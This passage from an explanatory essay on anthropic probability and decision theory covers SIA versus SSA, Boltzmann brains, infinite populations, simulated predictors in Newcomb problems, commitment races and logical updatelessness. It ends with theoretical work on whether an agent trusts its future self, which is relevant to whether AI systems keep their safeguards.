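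The contradiction also arises without copying. Another commenter derived it for a single person who may receive a false memory, and the post's author agreed, since such a person also doesn't know exactly who she is.

### Learning a rule from experience

Experience may be able to settle which rule is right, even if argument cannot. The 2018 post *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* describes a game in which people play many rounds and remember them all. Suppose that in each round an event with a probability of 1/11 turns you into 100 copies, and otherwise you remain as you are. Before each round, you choose whether everyone who comes out of it gets a dollar if the event happens or if it doesn't. SIA gives the event a weight of 100 × 1/11, compared with 10/11 for no event, so the odds are ten to one that you will find you were copied. Under SSA, they are ten to one that you will find you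 weren't.

A player who was sure of SSA but was copied in round after round would be tempted to reconsider. If she started with equal confidence in SSA and SIA, each round with copying would multiply her odds in favour of SIA by ten, and each round without it would divide them by ten. After five rounds with copying and three without, she would favour SIA by 100 to 1.

An updateless agent can behave as if it learned in this way. Suppose it values each person at the end of the game by the average of her SSA and SIA weights. A player who remembers many copyings knows that her choices mainly affect people with a high SIA weight and a low SSA weight. She therefore bets according to SIA, while a player who remembers few copyings bets according to SSA.

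But different players will learn different things. If eleven people play one round and the event happens to one of them, there are 110 people afterwards. A hundred of these have evidence for SIA, while ten of the eleven original players have a successor with evidence for SSA. An outsider who saw everyone's results would have no more reason than before to prefer either rule.

In the comments on the post, Armstrong objected that an agent could imitate any kind of updating in this way, even one that violates the rules of probability, if its designer assigned suitable values to its copies. The post concedes that from a neutral standpoint we can't tell what the agent is learning. An agent that gave no initial weight to SIA would never start acting on it, no matter how often it was copied.

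Nobody can run the full experiment without a way to copy minds. A Sleeping Beauty experiment could temporarily stand in for it, by waking the subject a hundred times if a coin weighted ten to one gives its less likely result, but she would lose her evidence when the experiment ended. The post's author also hoped that past events that changed the Earth's population might already favour one rule, but had no particular evidence in mind.

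### Boltzmann brains

Some cosmological models predict vast numbers of Boltzmann brains. According to Maggiani's *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, the standard model of cosmology is one of them if it holds indefinitely into the future. Most observers with our evidence would then be random fluctuations rather than people who evolved on a planet.

In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), Carroll argues that we should not accept a theory of this kind. We would believe it because of what telescopes have shown, but if it were true, our memories of telescopes would almost certainly be random and so would not be evidence for anything. He calls such theories cognitively unstable. In a later passage quoted in *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains* (2024), he proposes giving them a prior probability of zero, or very close to it. This protects science from the problem, but such a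 theory might still be true even if nobody could justifiably believe it.

*Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (2017) accepts that these theories are unstable but holds that conventional Bayesian reasoning is enough to rule them out. One such argument is that almost all fluctuations would have chaotic experiences, so an orderly experience is evidence against the theory. Whether this works depends on the rule for assigning credence. Suppose one theory implies a billion ordinary observers, one of whom has your exact evidence. A second theory implies the same observers plus 10³⁰ fluctuations, a thousand of whom also have your exact evidence.

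Under SSA, with all observers in the class, people with your evidence make up one billionth of the observers in the first universe and about 10⁻²⁷ of those in the second, so you should favour the first theory by about a billion billion to one. Under SIA, you should favour the second by about a thousand to one, because its universe contains 1,001 people who might be you and the first contains only one. FNC and the minimal class favour neither, because someone has your evidence in both. A universal prior also counts against fluctuations because, as a comment under *A relatively brief explanation of Boltzmann brains* points out, locating one takes more bits than locating a person in an orderly world.

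Maggiani finds serious problems with the existing responses, including the one that assigns low priors to unstable theories. He proposes treating the standard model as an effective theory, one that applies only within a certain domain. Physicists could then use it to explain what they observe without accepting what it implies about the endless future.

An updateless agent considers only the cases where its choice makes a difference. It can ignore brains that vanish immediately, for the reason dadadarren gave. *Boltzmann brain decision theory* also excludes any brain whose next experience has no connection with its decision, which leaves only brains that last a second or more and whose decisions have their normal effects. According to the post, brains formed by quantum fluctuations are generally too short-lived to qualify. Some other fluctuations could produce long-lasting simulations, but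 these are far less probable.

Boltzmann brains that last a little longer can change what a causal agent should do. Suppose the agent can have one unit of pleasure now by giving up ten units next year, and is 95% confident that it is a Boltzmann brain. If such a brain would vanish before the pleasure arrived, the agent should refuse, because its choice would matter only if it were living an ordinary life. If the brain would last ten seconds, long enough to feel the pleasure, accepting has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (1 − 10) = 0.5 units, so the agent should accept.

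An altruist who counts linked choices adds up the happiness of every brain that will decide as she does. This total could outweigh everything else even if she were sure that she was an ordinary person. But she can help only the brains that are considering the same question and will answer it as she does, so the time to cheer herself up is while she is thinking about Boltzmann brains. She should not try to be cheerful all the time for their sake, because her mood doesn't alter the moods of fluctuations elsewhere and only affects which of them happen to match her.

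This approach avoids much of the problem because most Boltzmann brains can do so little. An agent still cannot use it to find out whether she is about to dissolve. It also does not help with the Presumptuous Philosopher, whose copies all live long enough to win or lose their bets.

### Infinite populations

SIA sometimes gives no credences. Suppose there is an endless list of possible worlds, where world k has a prior probability of 1/2ᵏ and contains 2ᵏ people with your evidence. SIA gives each world a weight of 1/2ᵏ × 2ᵏ, or 1, so the weights have no finite total and cannot be scaled into probabilities. Armstrong notes that SIA fails whenever the expected number of people is infinite, as it is here even though every world is finite. Such lists are hard to exclude because a very short description can specify an enormous population.

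If some world with a positive prior probability contains infinitely many people with your evidence, SIA makes you certain that you are in such a world, but it doesn't determine which one. In one of Carlsmith's examples, God flips a coin and presses a button that creates infinitely many copies of you, once on heads and twice on tails. There are infinitely many copies either way, so the ratio that makes Beauty a thirder is undefined. Under SSA, you must be certain that you are not in a world where the reference class is infinite but only finitely many of its members have your evidence.

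FNC gives credences in infinite worlds, but experiments no longer change them. Astronomers measure the background radiation of space at about three degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe where the true figure was one degree, some astronomers would still measure three by mistake. It is therefore certain that someone would have our evidence whichever figure was true, so conditioning on it would not favour either figure.

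Anthropic decision theory can still recommend choices here if the agent's utility has an upper limit. Suppose a total altruist considers a bet that pays each person $1, whichever world in the endless list is real. Each world adds 1 to her expected gain, so the total is infinite. If her utility stops rising once the total gain reaches $1,000, the first nine worlds add 1 each and all the others together add about 2, for a total of about 11, which she can compare with other bets. Armstrong says that a finite number of options would also be enough, but this is doubtful without a limit on utility, since two options might both have infinite expected value.

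A drawback of the limit is that after the first $1,000 she no longer cares whether anyone else benefits. Carlsmith argues that infinities cause so many problems of this kind in ethics that they rule out a simple utilitarianism whose supporters accept all its consequences. He takes some comfort that expected utility theory and population ethics have the same trouble as SIA, yet people still use them in finite cases. But someone who uses SIA to judge whether the universe is infinite can't confine herself to finite cases.

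## Which other decisions move with one's own

Most of the calculations so far assume exact copies, whose choices an agent can treat as one. But an agent may also have to consider a copy with slightly different memories, a copy that exists only inside a predictor, or someone else who thinks in much the same way. She then has to judge how far the other's choice varies with hers, and this judgment can matter as much as her credence in a coin toss.

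### Near-copies

An evidential twin presses Give ($3 for her sister) instead of Keep ($1 for herself) if the chance that they both press the same button is above 2/3. Suppose her sister reasons exactly as she does with probability s, and otherwise presses a button at random. The chance of a match is then s + (1 − s)/2, which is above 2/3 when s is above 1/3. If s is 60%, they match 80% of the time, so Give is worth $2.40 to her and Keep $1.60. If s is 20%, they match 60% of the time, so Give is worth $1.80 and Keep $2.20.

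The value of s depends on which differences affect the twins' reasoning. If one wears a blue hat and the other a red one, their choices will probably still match. Suppose instead that one twin sees a light that means her sister has already chosen. Some people who would otherwise press Give would then decide that it's too late to make a difference, and press Keep. The twin who sees the light needs to know whether pressing Give anyway is evidence about what her sister, who saw no light, chose. She may not be able to learn this from practice rounds, because with play money the twins might press buttons on a whim and soon make different choices, even though they would match when real money was at stake.

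### Beliefs that make themselves true

Armstrong uses "linkings" to extend anthropic decision theory to agents who are not identical. A linking between two agents is a restriction on the joint decisions they could reach, such as "both will decide alike". A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true whenever they both believe it.

If both twins believe they will press the same button, each expects $3 from Give and $1 from Keep, so both press Give and the belief is true. If both believe they will press different buttons, each expects nothing from Give and $4 from Keep, so both press Keep and the belief is false. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking, such as the first belief, with any agent who would do the same. The agent then uses the prior to choose the best act given that linking.

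More than one belief can pass this test. Armstrong notes that causal decision theory also relies on a self-confirming linking, which is roughly the belief that the other agent will choose as if the two decisions were independent. Twins who believe this both press Keep, as they expected. To explain why agents might prefer the cooperative linking, he imagines a magical brand that forces its bearer to cooperate with everyone else who has it. A causal agent already in the situation would refuse the brand, but a common ancestor would want all her descendants to take it.

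In his worked example, Beauty's coupon costs x at each waking and pays $1 on tails. Both copies want money for the same cause, but each has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour. If a copy likes the colour, the coupon is worth five cents more to her, but she gets nothing from the other copy's enjoyment of it.

If they expect to act alike, both buy at any price below 2/3 of a dollar, because the coupon is then worth buying whatever one thinks of the colour. Above 2/3 + 0.05, or about 72 cents, both refuse. The belief that they will act alike is therefore self-confirming in both ranges, but it can fail in between. At 69 cents, a copy who believes it and likes the colour values buying at

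1/2 × (−0.69 + 0.05) + 1/2 × (2 × 0.31 + 0.05),

a gain of 1.5 cents, so she buys. Without the five cents, the same calculation gives a loss of 3.5 cents, so a copy who doesn't like the colour refuses. (By this calculation the failures stop at 70 cents, so Armstrong's upper limit is a cautious one.)

If the copies drop the belief that they will act alike in this range, each counts only her own purchase. At a price of 69 cents, even a copy who likes the colour then expects to lose 14 cents, so neither buys. They do act alike, but only because they dropped the belief that they would. A planner who counted every copy's pleasure in the colour could do better by telling each to buy only if she likes it, which gains two cents on average. UDT1.1 can find this policy because it compares whole maps from inputs to acts.

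Agents who differ can also disagree about who should get more. Suppose two agents receive nothing unless they follow the same plan. Plan A gives $5 to the first and $1 to the second, and plan B does the reverse. The beliefs "both will follow A" and "both will follow B" are each self-confirming, so the agents have to bargain, possibly without any way to communicate. Identical agents avoid this problem because neither can expect to gain at the other's expense when both use the same strategy. Armstrong says his theory is incomplete without a fair or agreed method of dividing the gains. He also leaves aside linkings that are likely but not certain, such as the one between the sisters who match 80% of the time.

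### One simulation and many boxes

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist may leave the open box and its $1,000 if she thinks she might be the predictor's simulation, because the simulation's choice determines whether the closed box holds a million dollars.

But a predictor needs only one simulation to predict any number of identical agents. If N real copies each face a pair of boxes, then under SIA the agent's credence that she is the simulation is 1/(N + 1). With a million copies she is almost certainly real, so she seems to have no reason to give up the $1,000.

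This changes if she values all the copies' money equally. If she is the simulation, taking one box fills N closed boxes. If she is real, it costs $1,000. The expected advantage of taking one box is therefore

1/(N + 1) × N × $1,000,000 − N/(N + 1) × $1,000 = N/(N + 1) × $999,000.

This is positive for every N. She is N times less likely to be the simulation than to be a real copy, but the simulation's choice affects N closed boxes. Taylor's theorem that CDT with SIA always permits the best policy covers this case.

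A purely indexical causal agent, however, who cares only about what she herself receives, takes both boxes for every N, including N = 1. If she is the simulation, she gets nothing whatever she does, because the predictor will switch her off. If she is real, taking both boxes earns her an extra $1,000. She may hope that the simulation took one box, but it has the same selfish values, and she doesn't think her own choice can influence it.

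Suppose instead that a simulated agent cares about one particular real copy. Taking one box is then better only if the chance of being the simulation is above 1/1,001, so N must be below 1,000. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* argues that even a small chance of being the simulation is enough, because taking one box can multiply the payoff by a thousand. That is correct down to a chance of about one in a thousand. Below that, the argument works only if the agent cares about more than one copy.

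The same post covers a version in which the agent can see what is in both boxes. The predictor must then choose what to show the simulation, and the best policy depends on that choice.

| The agent's policy | Payoff if the simulation sees a full box | Payoff if the simulation sees an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever she sees | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both whatever she sees | $1,000 | $1,000 |
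| Take one if it is full, both if it is empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both if it is full, one if it is empty | $0 | $1,001,000 |

A causal agent gets the best payoff in either column if she wants money for the real copy and knows what the simulation sees. If the simulation sees an empty box, an agent who sees a full one knows she is real and takes both boxes, but an agent who sees an empty one may be the simulation, so she takes only one box.

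### Predictors that only partly resemble the agent

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far this approach extends. They begin with a predictor that is right 75% of the time. An agent can model it as tossing a coin, then filling the box at random on heads or simulating her on tails. This setup has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, with one instance of the agent on heads and two on tails. Under SIA she is the simulation with probability 1/3, and under SSA with probability 1/4.

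With a million dollars at stake, both answers lead her to take one box. But suppose the closed box can hold only $2,500. In advance, the better plan is to take one box, which is worth $1,875, compared with $1,625 for taking both. A causal agent who uses SIA calculates that taking one box is worth about $167 more than taking both (1/3 × 2,500 − 2/3 × 1,000), so she follows the plan. If she uses SSA, the difference is −$125 (1/4 × 2,500 − 3/4 × 1,000), so she departs from the plan and takes both.

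In their harder example, which has no predictor, Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as testifying unless she stays silent both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both stay silent, 5 if only she testifies, 2 if both testify and 0 if only Theodora does. Dorothea believes that if she stays silent with probability p, Theodora will stay silent on each occasion with probability F = 1/6 + 2p² − 4p³/3.

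Dorothea can reproduce this formula by imagining that Theodora runs three simulations of her each time, then copies the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise does the opposite. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so under SIA her credence in being the real one is 1/7. Her expected payoff is 3F² + 2(1 − p), which is highest when she stays silent about 88% of the time. That policy yields about 2.19, while always staying silent or always testifying yields 2.08.

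CDT with these credences permits the best policy, but it also permits always testifying, because if every other simulation testifies, one that stays silent won't change any majority. CDT with SIA already had this weakness with exact copies, where it also permitted the best policy without selecting it.

Many other formulas don't match any fixed number of simulations. Cooper and colleagues prove that a series of increasingly accurate models can still approach the best policy if Theodora's behaviour varies continuously with Dorothea's. If it also varies smoothly, they can assign suitable credences without mentioning simulations. But when Theodora's behaviour can jump, as with a predictor that fills a box only if the agent's chance of taking one box is at least 50%, no reasonable rule for such credences always makes CDT compatible with the best policy. Their results also assume that, once everyone's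 policy is fixed, choices at different times are statistically independent.

The credences are hard to take literally. Dorothea knows her own name and her sister's, yet the method makes her 6/7 confident that she is a process in Theodora's head. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that acts exactly as she does, whether or not it simulates her. A sceptic can accept the arithmetic as a way to track what depends on Dorothea's choice but deny that it describes where she might be. Either way, Dorothea needs to know the formula for Theodora's behaviour before she can use the method, which doesn't supply it.

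### When the coin is a digit of pi

The green-room problem uses a digit of pi as a logical coin. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit can give each outcome a credence of 50%, as with a coin toss. But unlike the result of a toss, the digit could not have been different, and an agent can work it out just by thinking.

An updateless agent follows the policy that is best by its prior, but this doesn't specify how much mathematics the prior should include. In the green rooms, the agent should use all the mathematics it can. If every copy calculates the digit and accepts the paperclip bet only if the digit is 1, they gain one paperclip on heads and lose none on tails, an average gain of half a paperclip. If they refuse without calculating, they gain nothing.

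Now suppose Omega uses the digit for the counterfactual mugging and asks for $100 if the digit is 1. Under a prior that gives each value 50%, paying is still the better policy. An agent that calculates the digit when Omega asks, and refuses if it is 1, will always refuse and can never win the $10,000. So in this case the agent should ignore the result of its calculation.

It is unclear how far back the agent should go. Suppose it chooses its policy after a rough calculation has made it 99% confident that the digit is 1. Paying then has an expected gain of 0.01 × 10,000 − 0.99 × 100 = $1. At 99.9% confidence, it has an expected loss of $89.90. An agent that chooses before doing any mathematics avoids this, but it might start out 99.9% confident that the digit is 1 for no good reason. It also can't ignore all mathematics, because it needs arithmetic to compare the policies.

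A logically updateless agent ignores some of its mathematical conclusions when choosing a policy. Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists making this idea work as an open problem.

### If the program had returned something else

An updateless agent compares two acts by considering what would happen if its program returned each of them. But a program returns only one output for a given input. If it returns "refuse", then "the program returns 'accept'" is mathematically false, like "7 × 9 = 42". In ordinary logic a false statement implies every statement, so accepting implies both that the world is saved and that it is destroyed.

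This can lead an agent into a bad choice that seems to justify itself. Suppose an agent must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note, and acts on whatever it can prove about the consequences. If it could prove that it will take the $5, it could also prove that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing. It would then take the $5 because of that second proof, which would make the first conclusion true.

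Demski and colleagues use conditional probabilities instead. Their agent has a name for its own policy but doesn't know the policy's details, so it can't immediately tell whether "my policy accepts" is true or false. It calculates the utility it would expect if it learned that the statement was true. This works as long as the agent remains unsure what it will do, because the usual definition of conditional probability doesn't allow conditioning on something with a probability of zero.

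Conditional probabilities can also connect a choice to things it doesn't affect. Suppose a reliable predictor tells a woman that she will turn her head to the right if and only if a certain asteroid will miss the Earth. Turning right would then be evidence that the asteroid will miss, so she might turn right to save the planet. A more sensible explanation is that the predictor foresaw which way she would turn and then looked for an asteroid to match. If she had turned left, it would have named a different asteroid. Her choice therefore affects which asteroid the predictor names, but not any asteroid's orbit. But because she has already heard the name, conditioning on everything she knows makes her choice appear to determine that asteroid's path.

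To handle this case, a theory would need to specify which facts stay fixed and which vary when an agent imagines a different output. Holding fixed everything the choice doesn't cause would solve the asteroid problem, but it would also hold fixed what the agent's copies do. Dai lists this as another open problem, asking how to define such conditionals and whether any definition leads to reasonable decisions.

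### Racing to commit

The output of another agent's program is also a mathematical fact that an agent might work out by thinking, which causes trouble when the two agents' interests conflict. Suppose Alice can cheat Bob, and Bob can then punish her, though doing so also harms him. Once she has cheated, punishing her gains him nothing, so standard game theory predicts that a rational Bob won't punish her and that she will cheat. But if Alice can predict Bob accurately, an updateless Bob will punish cheating, because this policy deters her.

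But Alice can be updateless too. She can adopt a policy of cheating no matter what she predicts about Bob, and expect him to foresee this and conclude that punishment is pointless. It is stable for Alice never to cheat while Bob always punishes cheating, but also for Alice always to cheat while Bob never punishes. When the players ignored commitments, the order of their moves determined a single outcome. Updateless players choose their policies as if they were moving at the same time, so more outcomes are possible and they have no rule for selecting one.

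Each player can therefore gain by fixing her policy before she works out what the other will do, since the other must then adapt to it. The player who thinks least before committing has the advantage. If both commit early to never giving way, both suffer. Logical updatelessness does not reliably solve this problem. An agent that ignores what it has worked out about its rival can't be pressured by the rival's commitment, but if the rival really has committed, ignoring this leads to the collision that both wanted to avoid.

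Kosoy argues that no decision theory can do best against every opponent. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose that if only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4, and that a crash is far worse for both. A driver following any sane theory would swerve for a rock with "straight" written on it, so the rock gets 4. If two drivers both followed an ideal theory, the outcome would have to be symmetric, such as a shared coin toss to decide who swerves, which is worth 2.5 to each. The rock therefore does better against a driver following the ideal theory than a second such driver would.

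### Two updateless agents and one causal agent

An opponent can exploit updateless agents without making any threat. In Dai's mixed population, where nobody can tell the two kinds apart, causal agents do better than updateless ones. Suppose the population has three members, two updateless and one causal, who are paired at random to press the twins' buttons once. The causal agent presses Keep. An updateless agent's partner is equally likely to be updateless or causal. The updateless agents press Give, because each then expects 1/2 × $3, or $1.50, whereas each would get $1 if they pressed Keep.

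The causal agent always meets an updateless one, so she receives $3 from her partner and $1 from her own button, $4 in total. If she became updateless, all three agents would press Give and she would get $3. She therefore has no reason to change, unlike the woman who rewrote her decision rule because she expected to meet her own duplicates. Dai asks how anyone can call UDT an advance over CDT if a causal agent can have good reason not to adopt it.

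The causal agent has this advantage only if the updateless agents can't recognise her. If they could, they would press Keep against her and she would get only $1. The advantage also depends on the proportion of agents who are updateless. An updateless agent expects 3f dollars from Give, where f is the chance that her partner is also updateless, so Give is better only when f is above 1/3. The case counts against the claim that every agent, on reflection, would want to become updateless. It doesn't show that the updateless agents choose badly, since two of them paired together would each get less if both pressed Keep.

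In the discussion under *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Kosoy answered Dai with unpublished work on agents that haggle. Each agent starts by demanding the best payoff it could get and gradually lowers its demand. When a group of agents can guarantee all its members what they currently demand, that group fixes its strategy and the other agents continue. Three identical hagglers in Dai's game all cooperate. If one lowers its demands much more slowly than the other two, it may defect while they cooperate. If all three lower their demands at very different speeds, they may all defect.

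A causal agent could therefore become a haggler without losing her advantage, provided she lowered her demands slowly enough. But if every agent can choose its own speed, they are playing chicken again, this time over who will lower their demands more slowly. Kosoy withdrew an earlier claim that hagglers always reach an outcome where no one could do better without someone else doing worse. She had also not yet found the exact conditions a learning algorithm must meet to haggle in this way.

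### Trusting a successor

An agent's later self is another agent whose choices it may be unable to predict. Demski and colleagues say an agent at one moment trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that later self when given the chance. They hope results about trust will eventually help show whether an AI system would keep its safeguards and when people can justifiably trust its decisions. They describe their proofs as sketches that are a long way from practical use.

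Earlier research studied agents that act only on what they can prove. Löb's theorem is an obstacle for these agents because it implies, roughly, that a consistent proof system can't prove that whatever it proves is true. Such an agent therefore can't approve a successor merely because the successor will rely on the same kind of proof. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that agents who reason with probabilities avoid this obstacle, but he didn't prove that they would trust their successors.

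The main 2025 proof gives such a result for UDT1.0, which chooses one response at a time. Suppose the agent is considering an act that would also determine its response to another observation.

1. By a fairness assumption, this act is worth the same as pretending to perform it while already being disposed to give that response.
2. That can't be worth more than the best possible pair of a present act and a later response.
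3. The agent knows that its later self will choose whichever response UDT1.0 rates highest, though not which one that will be.
4. If it is sure that this response belongs to the best pair, and doesn't underestimate its value, it expects to do at least as well by leaving its later self alone.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the response belongs to the best pair. In the problem of the red and green buttons, this assumption fails if the agent expects its other press to be red. The theorem excludes such cases but doesn't explain how an agent could avoid them. The agent must also form expectations about its own expectations, and the known framework for doing this consistently is too demanding to compute.

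Permanent changes raise a separate difficulty. An agent can't learn from experience whether an endless series of modifications was a good idea, because it will never have observed all the consequences. Demski and colleagues think they can considerably relax their limit of one modified response per act, but they expect some limit to remain for agents that learn.

For an agent uncertain about mathematics, they start from logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and others published in 2016. The usual Dutch book test is too strict here, since a bookmaker who has done more of the mathematics can always win money from someone who has done less. Logical induction requires only that an agent's beliefs not be easy to exploit, judged by how complicated the bookmaker's strategy is and how much computation it needs.

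UDT doesn't fit easily into this framework because its policies map observations to acts, and an agent that has just thought for an hour may have observed nothing new. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's whole state of belief as its observation. At any moment, a statement describing that state is far longer than any statement the agent has yet assigned a probability to. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification of logical induction that deals with this problem.

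Martín Soto and Demski had already obtained a version of UDT for such agents in 2023, but Demski and colleagues consider it a poor one, and it didn't lead to a theorem about trust. They now conjecture that further conditions would be enough. One is that the expected values of two quantities should add up to the expected value of their sum. Another is that an agent that believes a general statement should believe each instance of it as strongly, including instances too long for it to have considered yet.
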